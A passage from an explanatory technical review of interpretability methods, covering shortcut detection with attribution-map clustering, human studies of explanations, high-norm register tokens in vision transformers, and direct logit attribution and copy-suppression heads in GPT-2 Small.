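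Both results are possible because of the small constant $C_2$ in SSIM's covariance factor. For two unrelated noise maps with standard deviation $\sigma$, that factor is roughly

$$\frac{C_2}{2\sigma^2 + C_2},$$

where $C_2$ is usually 0.0009 for pictures with brightness from 0 to 1. Strong noise with $\sigma = 0.3$ gives 0.005, while faint noise with $\sigma = 0.005$ gives 0.95. The same SSIM can therefore mean different things depending on how the maps are scaled, and a rule of thumb for "weak" and "high" similarity doesn't carry over from one experiment to another.

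Cardozo and colleagues propose a more interpretable test. They trained 100 networks on data with a planted square, stripe or noise pattern and 100 on data without it. They used maps from 70 networks of each kind to train a classifier that predicts from a map whether its network relies on the pattern, then tested the classifier on maps from the remaining networks. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the classifier was right 51% of the time on maps of random noise. With integrated gradients, it was right 72–83% of the time on one set of artificial shapes and 99–100% on another.

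More surprisingly, the classifier also beat guessing on pictures that lacked the planted pattern and came from classes never paired with it. Its accuracy was 59–69% on one dataset and 98–100% on the other, although the researchers saw nothing in the second dataset's maps that a person could have used. So the maps contain traces of a shortcut even when the picture lacks the pattern. But the classifier learned to recognise those traces from 140 networks labelled by whether they had that shortcut, and an engineer with one network and an unknown shortcut can't build such a training set.

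### Patterns over many maps

One reply to these results is that people should not search for unknown shortcuts one map at a time. A bright corner is easy to dismiss in one photograph's map but harder to dismiss when it appears in a fifth of the maps. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), a method for finding such patterns. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching people's reactions.

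Their best-known example also involves horses. They compared a neural network with an older type of classifier, which summarises small image patterns statistically, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses about equally well. LRP maps showed that the neural network relied on the horse and rider, but the older classifier relied on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag naming their source. Researchers had used the collection for years without noticing the tags.

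The team confirmed this by editing photographs. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs greatly weakened the older classifier's answer but barely changed the neural network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

SpRAy looks for such strategies by grouping similar maps. It first shrinks all the maps to the same small size. It then calculates the similarity of each pair, for which a common choice is

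$$s_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are two maps and $\sigma$ sets how close they must be to count as similar. The similarities form a matrix $S$. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the eigenvalues of

$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

show how many groups there are. For example, take two identical maps that highlight the corner and two identical maps that highlight the horse, with a similarity of 0.1 between the pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1 and 1. The large gap after the second value indicates two groups, and the eigenvector for 0.18, which is $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, shows which maps belong to which.

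SpRAy found four groups of maps for the horse photographs. One group highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted the source tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. SpRAy separated these two because it groups maps by where the bright areas are, not by what they mean.

The researchers already knew about the source tag from individual maps, so the result for horses shows only that SpRAy can rediscover a known fault. The result for aeroplanes is better evidence, because SpRAy found a fault that people had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes. The neural network needed square pictures, so software had padded the edges of the photographs, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. SpRAy revealed a group of maps that highlighted this padding. Changing the type of padding strongly affected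 the network's output, which confirmed that the padding mattered.

### Successors to the clustering method

*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extends SpRAy by scoring each class according to how cleanly its maps separate into groups. When there are hundreds of classes, people can then start with the most suspicious ones. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) uses SpRAy on brain scans, where the shortcut comes from skull-stripping, the removal of the skull from a scan before analysis.

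Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, use clustering as the start of a longer search. Skin-cancer classifiers, for example, may learn that a plaster next to a mole means that the mole is harmless, because plasters appear mostly in photographs of harmless moles. Once clustering or another method has turned up a few pictures with plasters, the researchers estimate a direction $v$ in the network's internal activations that corresponds to plasters. They then give every other picture $x$ a score,

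$$b(x) = v \cdot a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the list of activations for that picture. A person checks the highest-scoring pictures, corrects the labels, and the software estimates $v$ again. To find $v$, the researchers use the covariance between activations and labels instead of a classifier's weights, because weights also reflect distracting signals, as they do with suppressor variables.

This approach revealed both planted and naturally occurring artifacts in skin photographs, images of the gut, chest radiographs and heart recordings. It saves a great deal of labelling, but someone still has to recognise from the initial examples that a plaster is a shortcut and not a sign of disease.

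### What clustering still misses

According to Pahde and colleagues, clustering maps of the input works for shortcuts that occupy a small area in a similar place in each picture. It works poorly for slight changes in colour or brightness across the whole picture, and should also work poorly for the blurred backgrounds. Clustering scores from the network's internal layers helps, because different visual properties of the same area can activate different units in those layers.

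Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy under harder conditions. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 pictures, and the shortcut was almost perfectly correlated with at least one label. The rarest combinations of label and shortcut had only eight training pictures each. Those pictures matter most because the shortcut gives the wrong answer for them.

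SpRAy sorted the pictures well when the shortcut was the brightness of a plain background. It failed completely when the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was the person's gender, which affects the whole face. On some datasets between these extremes, its groups were usable, but its accuracy for a rare combination could be as low as 20%. Fully automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels, so a person had to choose and interpret the groups.

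Segmenting the image automatically doesn't solve this either. Adebayo and colleagues tried software that splits each radiograph into candidate regions for testing, but it isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

False alarms are a deeper problem for clustering. If a method highlights every hospital tag, even the maps of a model that ignores the tags will form a neat "tag" group. Looking at a thousand maps averages out random errors but not systematic ones. The horse and aeroplane results are convincing because the researchers then edited the photographs.

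Delzer and Bender got their most consistent results by training the model on edited pictures. An image generator changes a picture slightly so that the model's answer reverses, and a teacher judges whether the true label has changed too. If the model switches from "blond" to "not blond" when only the face's apparent gender has changed, it is relying on a shortcut, and the method adds the edited picture to the training set with its original label. On one version of the hair-colour task, this raised the average accuracy over the four combinations of label and gender from 76.2% to 87.2%. No other method exceeded 78.6%. However, the teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert, and in practice anyone who had such a network could use it instead of the faulty one.

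### Readers who don't know what to look for

These experiments had measured maps rather than people's decisions, so Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on the five-point scale from the team's 2020 study, where 5 was the most favourable rating. The researchers warned only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Participants saw the predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation.

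SmoothGrad supplied attribution maps. TCAV measured how strongly a class score responds to a concept, such as hospital tags, that someone has defined with example pictures. The third kind listed the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
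|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants rejected the spurious model only when they used TCAV and had been warned what kind of fault to look for. Attribution maps seemed to raise some doubt, since the spurious model's median rating was 3 with maps and 4 without. But the warning did not change the median rating of people who had maps.

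In the 2020 study, the median for a spurious model with SmoothGrad maps was 2. The shortcut there filled the whole background, and a small tag may be easier to overlook or excuse. TCAV's success also depends on somebody thinking to test for tags, so it can only confirm a shortcut that somebody already suspects.

### Clinicians with a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether maps protect doctors from a faulty model. The researchers gave 457 hospital clinicians in the United States descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest radiographs, and asked about three possible causes. Working alone, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Some of the AI predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards diagnosing pneumonia in anyone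 aged 80 or over.

The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the researchers added maps that highlighted irrelevant parts of the radiograph, accuracy recovered by only 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The odd maps were a valid sign that the predictions were unreliable, but most clinicians did not act on it. The 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the maps may have helped a little, but even a 7.2-point gain would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without the model.

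Maps may also add little when the model is good. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map. The last increase was not significant, and it could also be due to seeing the scan again, since the neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in that order.

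The review rated only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. One of these studies randomly assigned 118 people to explanations from LIME, LRP or a generator that edits the picture to change the diagnosis. The edited pictures scored best for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But the participants were not experts, and trust is a doubtful measure of success when the model may be faulty.

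In Jabbour and colleagues' study, the model was wrong and the map gave a clue to the reason. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* covers the opposite case, in which the explanation is false. For ten patients, the researchers shuffled and recombined the pairs of features and contributions in the model's list. Experts checked that none of the results matched a rare but plausible clinical situation. Clinicians then chose an insulin dose first on their own, then with the model's suggested dose, and finally with both that dose and the false explanation. Nobody told them it was false.

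This design isolates the effect of the explanation, because the suggested dose stays the same when the explanation is added. But ten patients are too few to estimate how often clinicians notice a false explanation. The researchers also judged the effect by combining the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. Rewarding confidence is awkward here, because a clinician who notices that an explanation makes no sense should become less confident, even if the suggested dose is right.

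### Stating the hypothesis before looking

Plausible maps can also mislead. In *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*, Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023) give the example of a clinician who uses a model to diagnose metabolic disorders. Several maps highlight fat in the liver. Fatty liver is a known metabolic condition, so the clinician assumes that the model has learned to recognise it. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to collect evidence for what one already believes and overlook the rest. The same bias can lead someone who expects models to rely on shortcuts to see a highlighted hospital tag and assume that the model is using it.

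Their remedy is to write down a hypothesis before looking at the maps, in the form "if $A$, then $B$". For a model that judges whether a road scene is dangerous, $A$ might be "the picture contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing" and $B$ "at least 80% of the attribution falls on the crossing". Software can then check every relevant picture and calculate the hypothesis's validity,

$$P(B \mid A),$$

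the share of pictures meeting condition $A$ for which the map meets condition $B$. A few striking examples can no longer settle the matter.

Validity doesn't measure how far each map is from the threshold, so Cinà and colleagues add two measures. They pick a reference map that fits the hypothesis and calculate the median distance of the other maps from it. They also calculate an AUC for how well this distance separates maps that fit the hypothesis from maps that don't.

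The AUC can be misleading. Suppose the crossing gets 5%, 8%, 12% and 40% of the attribution in four pictures, and the hypothesis requires at least 10%. With the 40% map as the reference, the distances are 35, 32, 28 and 0 points. Both maps that fit the hypothesis are closer to the reference than either map that doesn't, so the AUC is 1. With the 12% map as the reference, the distances for the same four maps are 7, 4, 0 and 28 points, and the AUC is 0.5. A high AUC here partly reflects how the test is built, so the validity and the full spread of the percentages are more informative.

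The approach did reveal a planted bias in a language model. The researchers trained one model on questions whose answers were always in the first sentence of a passage, and another on questions with answers spread throughout. SHAP assigned around half of the attribution to the first sentence in many passages for the biased model, but usually around 10% for the other model.

They also tested an image classifier that decided whether a red shape was big or small compared with the other shapes. It was 91.5% accurate, but the red shape and the largest and smallest shapes together generally received less than half of the attribution. SHAP may have misplaced some of the attribution, so Cinà and colleagues go too far in taking this as proof that the model relies on spurious correlations. They acknowledge elsewhere that the approach depends on faithful attributions, and they tried it only with SHAP.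 Resizing only the red shape would be a more direct test.

A written hypothesis also needs a comparison, because attributions can highlight hospital tags even in normal models. For the bone-age network, the hypothesis might be that the tag gets at least half of the attribution whenever a tagged radiograph is classified as pre-puberty. Running the same check on a network trained on radiographs without tags would show how often the tag gets that much attribution when the network hasn't learned to rely on it.

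## Bright background patches in vision transformers

In vision transformers, now a common type of image model, the highlighted region is often a few patches of blank wall or empty sky. These are harder to interpret than a hospital tag, which a reader can recognise and suspect. The model does use these positions, but mostly not for what the wall or sky looks like.

### Reading attention as an explanation

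A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, so a 224-by-224-pixel picture gives 196 of them. It turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token, which also encodes the patch's position. It also adds a summary token that belongs to no patch. Each layer updates every token using the others, and a classifier usually uses the summary token from the last layer.

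Tokens exchange information through attention. Each token $i$ produces a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, and receives

$$o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{m})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{m})},$$

where $m$ is the length of a query. The weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and sum to 1. The layer adds $o_i$ to the token's previous content and then passes each token through a small network. Several attention heads, each with its own queries, keys and values, run in parallel.

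An attention map shows how much the summary token attends to each patch in the last layer, averaged over heads and laid over the picture. People read it as an attribution map because the summary token seems to be a weighted average of the patches. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (Lappe and Giese, 2025) calls this belief the "patch integration assumption". The practice spread with DINO, a model trained without labels, whose attention maps often trace the main object.

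However, a patch's contribution depends on the length of its value vector as well as its attention weight. A sky patch with a weight of 0.6 and a value of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06, while a bird patch with a weight of 0.05 and a value of length 4 adds one of length 0.2. Also, by the last layer a token may no longer describe the patch it started from.

### Whole-image information in an empty patch

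The attention maps of DINOv2, DINO's successor, have a few bright spots in plain background. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found similar spots in OpenCLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, and in DeiT-III, which learns from labels. In the largest DINOv2 model, the tokens at these spots had unusually large norms. A token's norm is the length $\lVert h \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_k h_k^2}$ of its list of numbers $h$. Most norms were below 100, but 2.37% were above 150. The high norms appeared around layer 15 of 40, on patches that looked much like their neighbours.

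To find out what these tokens contained, the researchers trained linear models to recover various facts from a single token:

| Recovered from one token | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | Summary token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch's position (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| Patch's pixels (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 | not tested |
| ImageNet class (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
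| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

A patch of sky doesn't show the type of aircraft in front of it, so that information must have come from elsewhere in the image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse their tokens to store and process information about the whole image. However, the gain on ImageNet was only three points. A linear model can also detect information in a token without showing whether the transformer needs it.

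"Vision Transformers Need Registers" proposes training models with a few extra tokens, called registers, which don't correspond to any part of the image and are discarded at the end. In models trained this way, the high norms appeared only in the registers. In one comparison, classifying aircraft from a single high-norm patch was 73.3% accurate in a model without registers. In a model with one register, classifying from the register was 71.1% accurate, while accuracy from an ordinary patch stayed at about 15%. The bright spots also disappeared from the attention maps. On one dataset, a method that locates objects using the model's features improved from 35.3% to 55.4% correct with DINOv2 but got slightly worse with OpenCLIP.

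### Moving the spots without retraining

Retraining a large model takes a lot of compute. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, avoided retraining by tracing the effect to particular neurons and editing their activations. In an OpenCLIP model, the norms jumped after the small network in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at the high-norm patches. The researchers searched for such neurons in the layers leading up to the jump. For each one, they copied its highest activation to a position they chose and set its activation to zero everywhere else.

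The high norm and the summary token's attention moved to the chosen patch. The same edit to randomly chosen neurons had little effect, even with equally high activations, so large activations alone don't explain the result.

Moving the activations to an added blank token cleaned the maps much as trained registers do. OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 71.3%. DINOv2's score for locating objects rose from 32.2% to 53.8%, close to the 56.2% of a model trained with registers. OpenCLIP's score on that task barely changed.

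Jiang and colleagues also used the edit to hide text. CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, can misclassify an object if someone writes the name of another object on it. Such text caused errors on 50.5% of about 1,000 pictures. Moving the high norms onto the text cut this to 7.5%, about the same as covering the text's pixels (7.6%). A patch that takes on a high norm therefore loses most of its own content, even as it attracts more attention.

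### What a replication confirmed

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated the tests on more models. They confirmed the main findings for the largest DINOv2 model, including that registers clean its maps without reducing accuracy. Darcet and colleagues had found high norms only in the three largest of six DINOv2 sizes, but the replication also found them in small OpenCLIP and DeiT-III models. *Registers in Small Vision Transformers*, a separate replication, reports high norms in a small DeiT-III model.

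The contents of the tokens varied as well:

| Model | Position, ordinary patch | Position, high-norm patch | Class, ordinary patch | Class, high-norm patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, largest | 45.5% | 7.6% | 50.0% | 68.3% |
| DINOv2, small | 28.1% | 19.2% | 55.6% | 57.0% |
| DeiT-III, medium | 7.5% | 7.1% | 69.2% | 79.0% |
| OpenCLIP, base | 6.8% | 8.2% | 59.2% | 69.5% |
| Swin, small | 19.4% | 13.4% | 74.1% | 76.2% |
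| PVT, b2 | 37.8% | 100% | 69.3% | 63.5% |

Swin and PVT process the picture at several resolutions and have no summary token. In PVT the pattern reversed, with high-norm tokens better for position and worse for class. (A perfect score for position would be easy if those tokens always appeared in the same place.)

The researchers counted the top 2% of norms in every model as high, so the table lists "high-norm" tokens for the small DINOv2 although it has no distinct outliers. They also counted OpenCLIP's position result as support for the original claim, although predictions from its high-norm tokens were slightly more accurate and only their average distance from the right position was worse.

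### Strong attention and large norms

Baxevanakis and colleagues point out that Darcet and colleagues treated spots in the attention map and high norms as the same thing. In the second-largest DINOv2 model, Baxevanakis's team found spots in the attention map where the final layer's norms looked normal.

A longer token does not necessarily get more attention, because the model rescales each token before computing attention. Two tokens that point in the same direction, with lengths of 50 and 500, become nearly identical after rescaling and get nearly the same weight. The weight depends on how well the token's key matches the query.

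Their example is less clear-cut than it looks, though, because the replication measured norms in the last layer, where Jiang and colleagues noticed that this model's norms drop. Ma, Garg and Lucey (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, measured them one layer earlier and found an average norm of 523 for the background patches with the strongest attention, against 54 for other background patches.

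Strong attention can also have two different functions. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) note that attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing to add must still attend to some token. It can attend to a token whose value vector is close to zero, which leaves the other tokens almost unchanged, or to one whose value vector is of normal size, which adds nearly the same vector to every token.

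They found both kinds of head in the largest DINOv2 model. Heads of the near-zero kind, with values less than a fifth of the usual length, were mostly in early and middle layers, and the other kind was in deeper layers. The near-zero tokens still have a function. Setting their values to exactly zero changed little, but giving them ordinary values disrupted the model's final patch tokens.

### A clean map can still be unfaithful

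With registers, the last layer's attention output for the summary token has two parts:

$$o = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{patches}} a_j v_j + \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{registers}} a_j v_j$$

An attention map over the picture shows only the weights on the patches, not those on the registers. Lappe and Giese removed the contributions of the patches and the registers in turn. In the small and base DINOv2 models, the patches alone reproduced the full output almost perfectly, but in the largest model, the registers alone came closer than the patches alone. For one picture, the map was clean and plausible but a poor guide to what determined the output, because the patch contribution was nearly perpendicular to the full output (cosine similarity −0.009).

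In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) found a related problem by comparing each patch's token with the summary token. In a model trained on labels, the most similar patch was inside the box around the object in only 42.7% of pictures. Adding registers removed the high norms but did not raise this share, which was then 41.5%.

### Memory or constant?

Registers may not serve mainly as memory. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, replaced every register, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 pictures. This removed anything specific to a given picture from the registers, yet ImageNet accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points in all four sizes of DINOv2. Jiang and colleagues got a similar result in OpenCLIP, where setting the neurons behind the high norms to zero cut accuracy from 71.3% to 55.6%, but adding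 a constant key and value to each attention head fully restored it.

There is also good evidence that registers contain information about the picture. Lappe and Giese found that the largest register looked almost identical across pictures, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9989, but only because a few very large entries dominated the comparison. The model scales those entries down before it computes attention. Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026), in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, trained a decoder to rebuild pictures from patch tokens and registers. When they used the registers from a recoloured copy of a picture with the original patch tokens, the colours of the rebuilt picture shifted towards those of the copy.

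These results are compatible because a register can hold information that classification doesn't need, or that the summary token and the patches also carry. The 79.1% for aircraft therefore shows what a high-norm token contains, but not that the model's answer depends on that content.

### Where the information came from

Ma and colleagues traced the information to an earlier step, using 100 photographs and the second-largest DINOv2 model. Around layers 13 to 15, the background patches that would later stand out directed up to 40% of their attention to the summary token. These patches' norms rose sharply from about layer 17, and the summary token's attention concentrated on them around layers 18 to 20.

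The order of events alone doesn't prove a cause, so the researchers limited how much attention any patch could direct to the summary token:

| Limit | Norm of the bright patches | Norm of other background patches | Summary token's attention to the bright patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 523 | 54 | 0.286 |
| 0.2 | 289 | 52 | 0.216 |
| 0 | 124 | 49 | 0.115 |

The bright patches thus get much of their unusual content from the summary token, which gathers it from the whole picture. The summary token isn't the only cause, because even with the route closed, the bright patches' norm was more than twice that of other background patches. The bright patches lost 0.171 of the summary token's attention, while other background patches gained 0.080 and the object's patches gained only 0.035.

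### Change the pixels, then the token

A bright patch of background could still mean that the model relies on scenery, as the network trained on birds against sky did. A toy model shows how to tell the difference. Let $x_b$ be the background pixels, $x_o$ the object's pixels, and $h_b$ the late-layer token at the background position:

$$h_b = u\,x_b + w\,x_o, \qquad f = h_b$$

If $u = 0$ and $w = 1$, the background token stores information about the object, whereas if $u = 1$ and $w = 0$, the background itself is the evidence. The attention map can be the same in both cases.

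| Change | Token stores object information | Background is the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the background pixels | Output stays the same | Output changes |
| Alter the object's pixels | Output changes | Output stays the same |
| Set the internal token to zero | Output changes | Output changes |

Changing the pixels of a bright background patch tests whether the model relies on the background itself or uses the patch's token to hold information from elsewhere in the image. Changing the token can't distinguish these, because it only tests whether the model uses the information at that position, wherever it came from. A faithful attribution method that traces the output back to the pixels could also distinguish them, but an attention map can't, because it only traces back to the tokens.

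Shi and colleagues ran the pixel test on a model trained with ImageNet labels. They ranked patches by how similar their tokens were to the summary token, then masked them in the picture itself. Masking more than half of the patches, starting with the most similar, did not reduce accuracy and in one case raised it by 1.2 points. Masking the least similar 70% cut accuracy by up to 60 points. The high-ranking patches were mostly background, so the model's answers rarely depended on the background pixels. The researchers say the model uses background patches as "shortcuts", but they mean easy places to gather information about the object, not scenery that predicts the label.

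Their ranking doesn't use attention or norms, so the masked patches are not necessarily the bright ones. An average over ImageNet can also hide classes for which the background does matter. For a single odd map, a better test would be to replace the sky behind the bird with an equally plain background from another photograph. If the score for "bird" barely changes and the bright spot stays or moves to another blank patch, the model wasn't using the sky's appearance as evidence. A large drop in the score would suggest a background shortcut, provided similar edits to pictures of other classes don't cause the same drop.

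Deleting the token is not a sufficient test. OpenCLIP lost accuracy when its high norms disappeared, but a constant was enough to restore it, so a loss of accuracy doesn't by itself show that the token holds information about the particular picture. Replacing the token with its average over many pictures tests whether the model depends on anything specific to this picture. If swapping in the token from a picture of a dog shifts the prediction towards "dog", the token carries information about the class.

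Removing a token can also affect the output differently from what the attention map suggests. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines models that answer questions about pictures. In those with full attention, removing a strongly attended image token barely changed the answers. The freed attention went to a text token, not to the object the question was about.

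## Language-model components that argue against the right answer

Researchers who study language models often score the model's own components, rather than parts of the input, to find out which of them produced a particular word. Some components have a negative score for the right answer. Removing such a component can make the model worse, even though its negative score looks like a fault, much as a suppressor variable's negative weight does.

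### Direct logit attribution

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a logit for coming next. (The vocabulary really consists of tokens, which can be parts of words.) In a transformer, these scores come from a running sum called the residual stream. It starts as a vector $x_0$ that represents the latest word and its position, and each component $i$, such as an attention head, adds a vector $c_i$:

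$$r = x_0 + \sum_i c_i$$

The model divides $r$ by a scale $\sigma$, which measures how large its entries are, and takes the dot product with an output direction $u_w$ for each word $w$. Direct logit attribution gives component $i$ the score

$$a_i = \frac{u_w \cdot c_i}{\sigma}.$$

Apart from constants, the scores of all the components and of $x_0$ add up to the word's logit.

Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, the output directions are $(1, 0)$ for "Mary" and $(0, 1)$ for "John", and $\sigma = 1$.

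| Component | Vector added | "Mary" | "John" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start and early layers | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copying head | (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Negative head | (−2, 0) | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Sum | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The negative head lowers the score of the right answer, but "Mary" still wins.

In a real model, $\sigma$ depends on the whole sum, so removing one component rescales all the others, which direct logit attribution ignores. If $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the entries, it is 2.24 for the sum $(3, 1)$, and the negative head's score for the difference is −0.89. Without the head, the sum is $(5, 1)$ and $\sigma$ rises to 3.61. The difference therefore rises only from 0.89 to 1.11, so the head's true direct effect is about −0.2.

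In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. For the score of the correct next word, the attribution differed from the true direct effect by 49% of the true effect's average size. The error fell to zero in a version of the model they had retrained to use a fixed scale.

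### Two heads that lower the correct name

The sentence about Mary and John comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), a study of how GPT-2 Small completes such sentences. Across 100,000 examples, the logit of the correct name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time.

To find the heads responsible, the researchers also ran the model on versions of the sentences with three unrelated names. They substituted each head's output from that run into the original run, but only along the direct route to the final scores, so that later heads' outputs did not change. The substitution greatly reduced the correct name's lead for each of three heads, but increased it for two others, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 (counting from zero).

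These two heads attend to names just as the three helpful ones do, but they lower the score of the name they attend to, so the negative sign is not an artifact of the attribution formula. Wang and colleagues guessed that the two heads make the model's predictions less confident because training heavily penalises confident mistakes.

The task can't show what the heads are for, because the right answer is always a name that has already appeared in the sentence. A head that lowers the score of any repeated word would therefore look as if it worked against right answers.

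### What copy suppression does

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 7 in layer 10 on ordinary web text. They describe its main role in three steps. First, earlier layers predict a word already in the text, such as "love" after "All's fair in love and". The head then attends back to the earlier "love". Finally, it adds a vector that lowers that word's score, which leaves more probability for "war".

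They checked the steps separately. In a sample of the cases where the head improved predictions most, 80% fitted all three steps. The head's weights gave similar results across the whole vocabulary. For 85% of tokens, attending to the token made it one of the ten whose scores the head lowered most. For 96%, the head attended to the token more than to any other when the residual stream pointed towards that token alone.

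These results show that the head can suppress copying, but not that it does little else. To measure that, the researchers replaced it with a stripped-down version. For each earlier word, this version kept only the part of the head's output that lowered that same word's score, and only if the word was among the 5% that the model was predicting most strongly. They replaced everything else with averages. If $D$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the intact model's predictions, the share of the head's effect explained is

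$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{stripped}}}{D_{\text{removed}}},$$

where "removed" means replacing the head's whole direct effect with its average. The result was 76.9%. Restricting only which words the head could respond to preserved 95.2% of the effect, and restricting only what it could write preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained part lies in what the head writes. McDougall and colleagues also don't explain exactly when the head acts or how strongly.

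### Why lowering the right answer can help

Suppose that a model gives a repeated word a probability of 99%, that the word is right 90% of the time, and that only one other word is possible. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the word that actually comes next. On average it is

$$-0.9\ln 0.99 - 0.1\ln 0.01 \approx 0.47.$$

If a negative head lowers the probability to 90%, the average loss falls to 0.33. In nine cases out of ten, the head lowers the probability of the right answer and slightly increases the loss, but in the tenth it reduces the loss by much more.

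Evidence from GPT-2 Small is consistent with this. McDougall and colleagues found that the head reduces the model's overall loss and makes it less overconfident, while most other heads make it more overconfident.

The researchers add that this may be a side effect and not the reason such heads form. They also hypothesize that models first learn crude copying and then learn to suppress it. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed the name task through the training of Pythia, a family of models with saved checkpoints. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the correct name in only 32% of sentences, partly because several heads copied the repeated name. A head that lowers the repeated name's score developed later. Transplanting its final weights into the early checkpoints of three models recovered 35–68% of the eventual improvement. This order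 fits the hypothesis, but the head lowers the wrong name's score, so the result is only indirect evidence about heads that lower the right name's score.

### A contribution that later heads erase

The negative head's score was a fair guide to what it did. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head whose score was not. In a small four-layer model, they tracked how much of each head's output $c$ remained in the residual stream $r$ at later points, using the ratio

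$$\frac{r \cdot c}{\lVert c \rVert^2}.$$

For head 2 in layer 0, the ratio was about 1 after the head added its output, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the head's output. The researchers suggest that this frees space in the residual stream for other information.

The researchers tested whether the six heads were responding to the first one by subtracting the first head's output from the values that the six heads read, without changing the residual stream. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depends on the six heads reading the first head's output.

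Invented numbers show why this matters for attribution. Suppose that the first head adds 2.0 to a word's score and the later heads take away 1.8:

| Intervention | First head | Erasing heads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | −1.8 | 0.2 |
| Remove the first head's output only at the end | 0 | −1.8 | −1.8 |
| Remove it at the start, so that later heads react | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Direct logit attribution gives the head a score of 2.0, the change in the second row. But the model's prediction would change by only 0.2 if the head had been missing from the start. The score correctly measures the head's direct effect but is misleading as a measure of its overall importance.

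Copy suppression causes a milder version of the same problem. In the example with Mary and John, removing the copying head leaves the negative head with nothing to suppress, so the lead falls by 2 instead of the attributed 4. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three helpful heads in GPT-2 Small, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the compensation by later heads.

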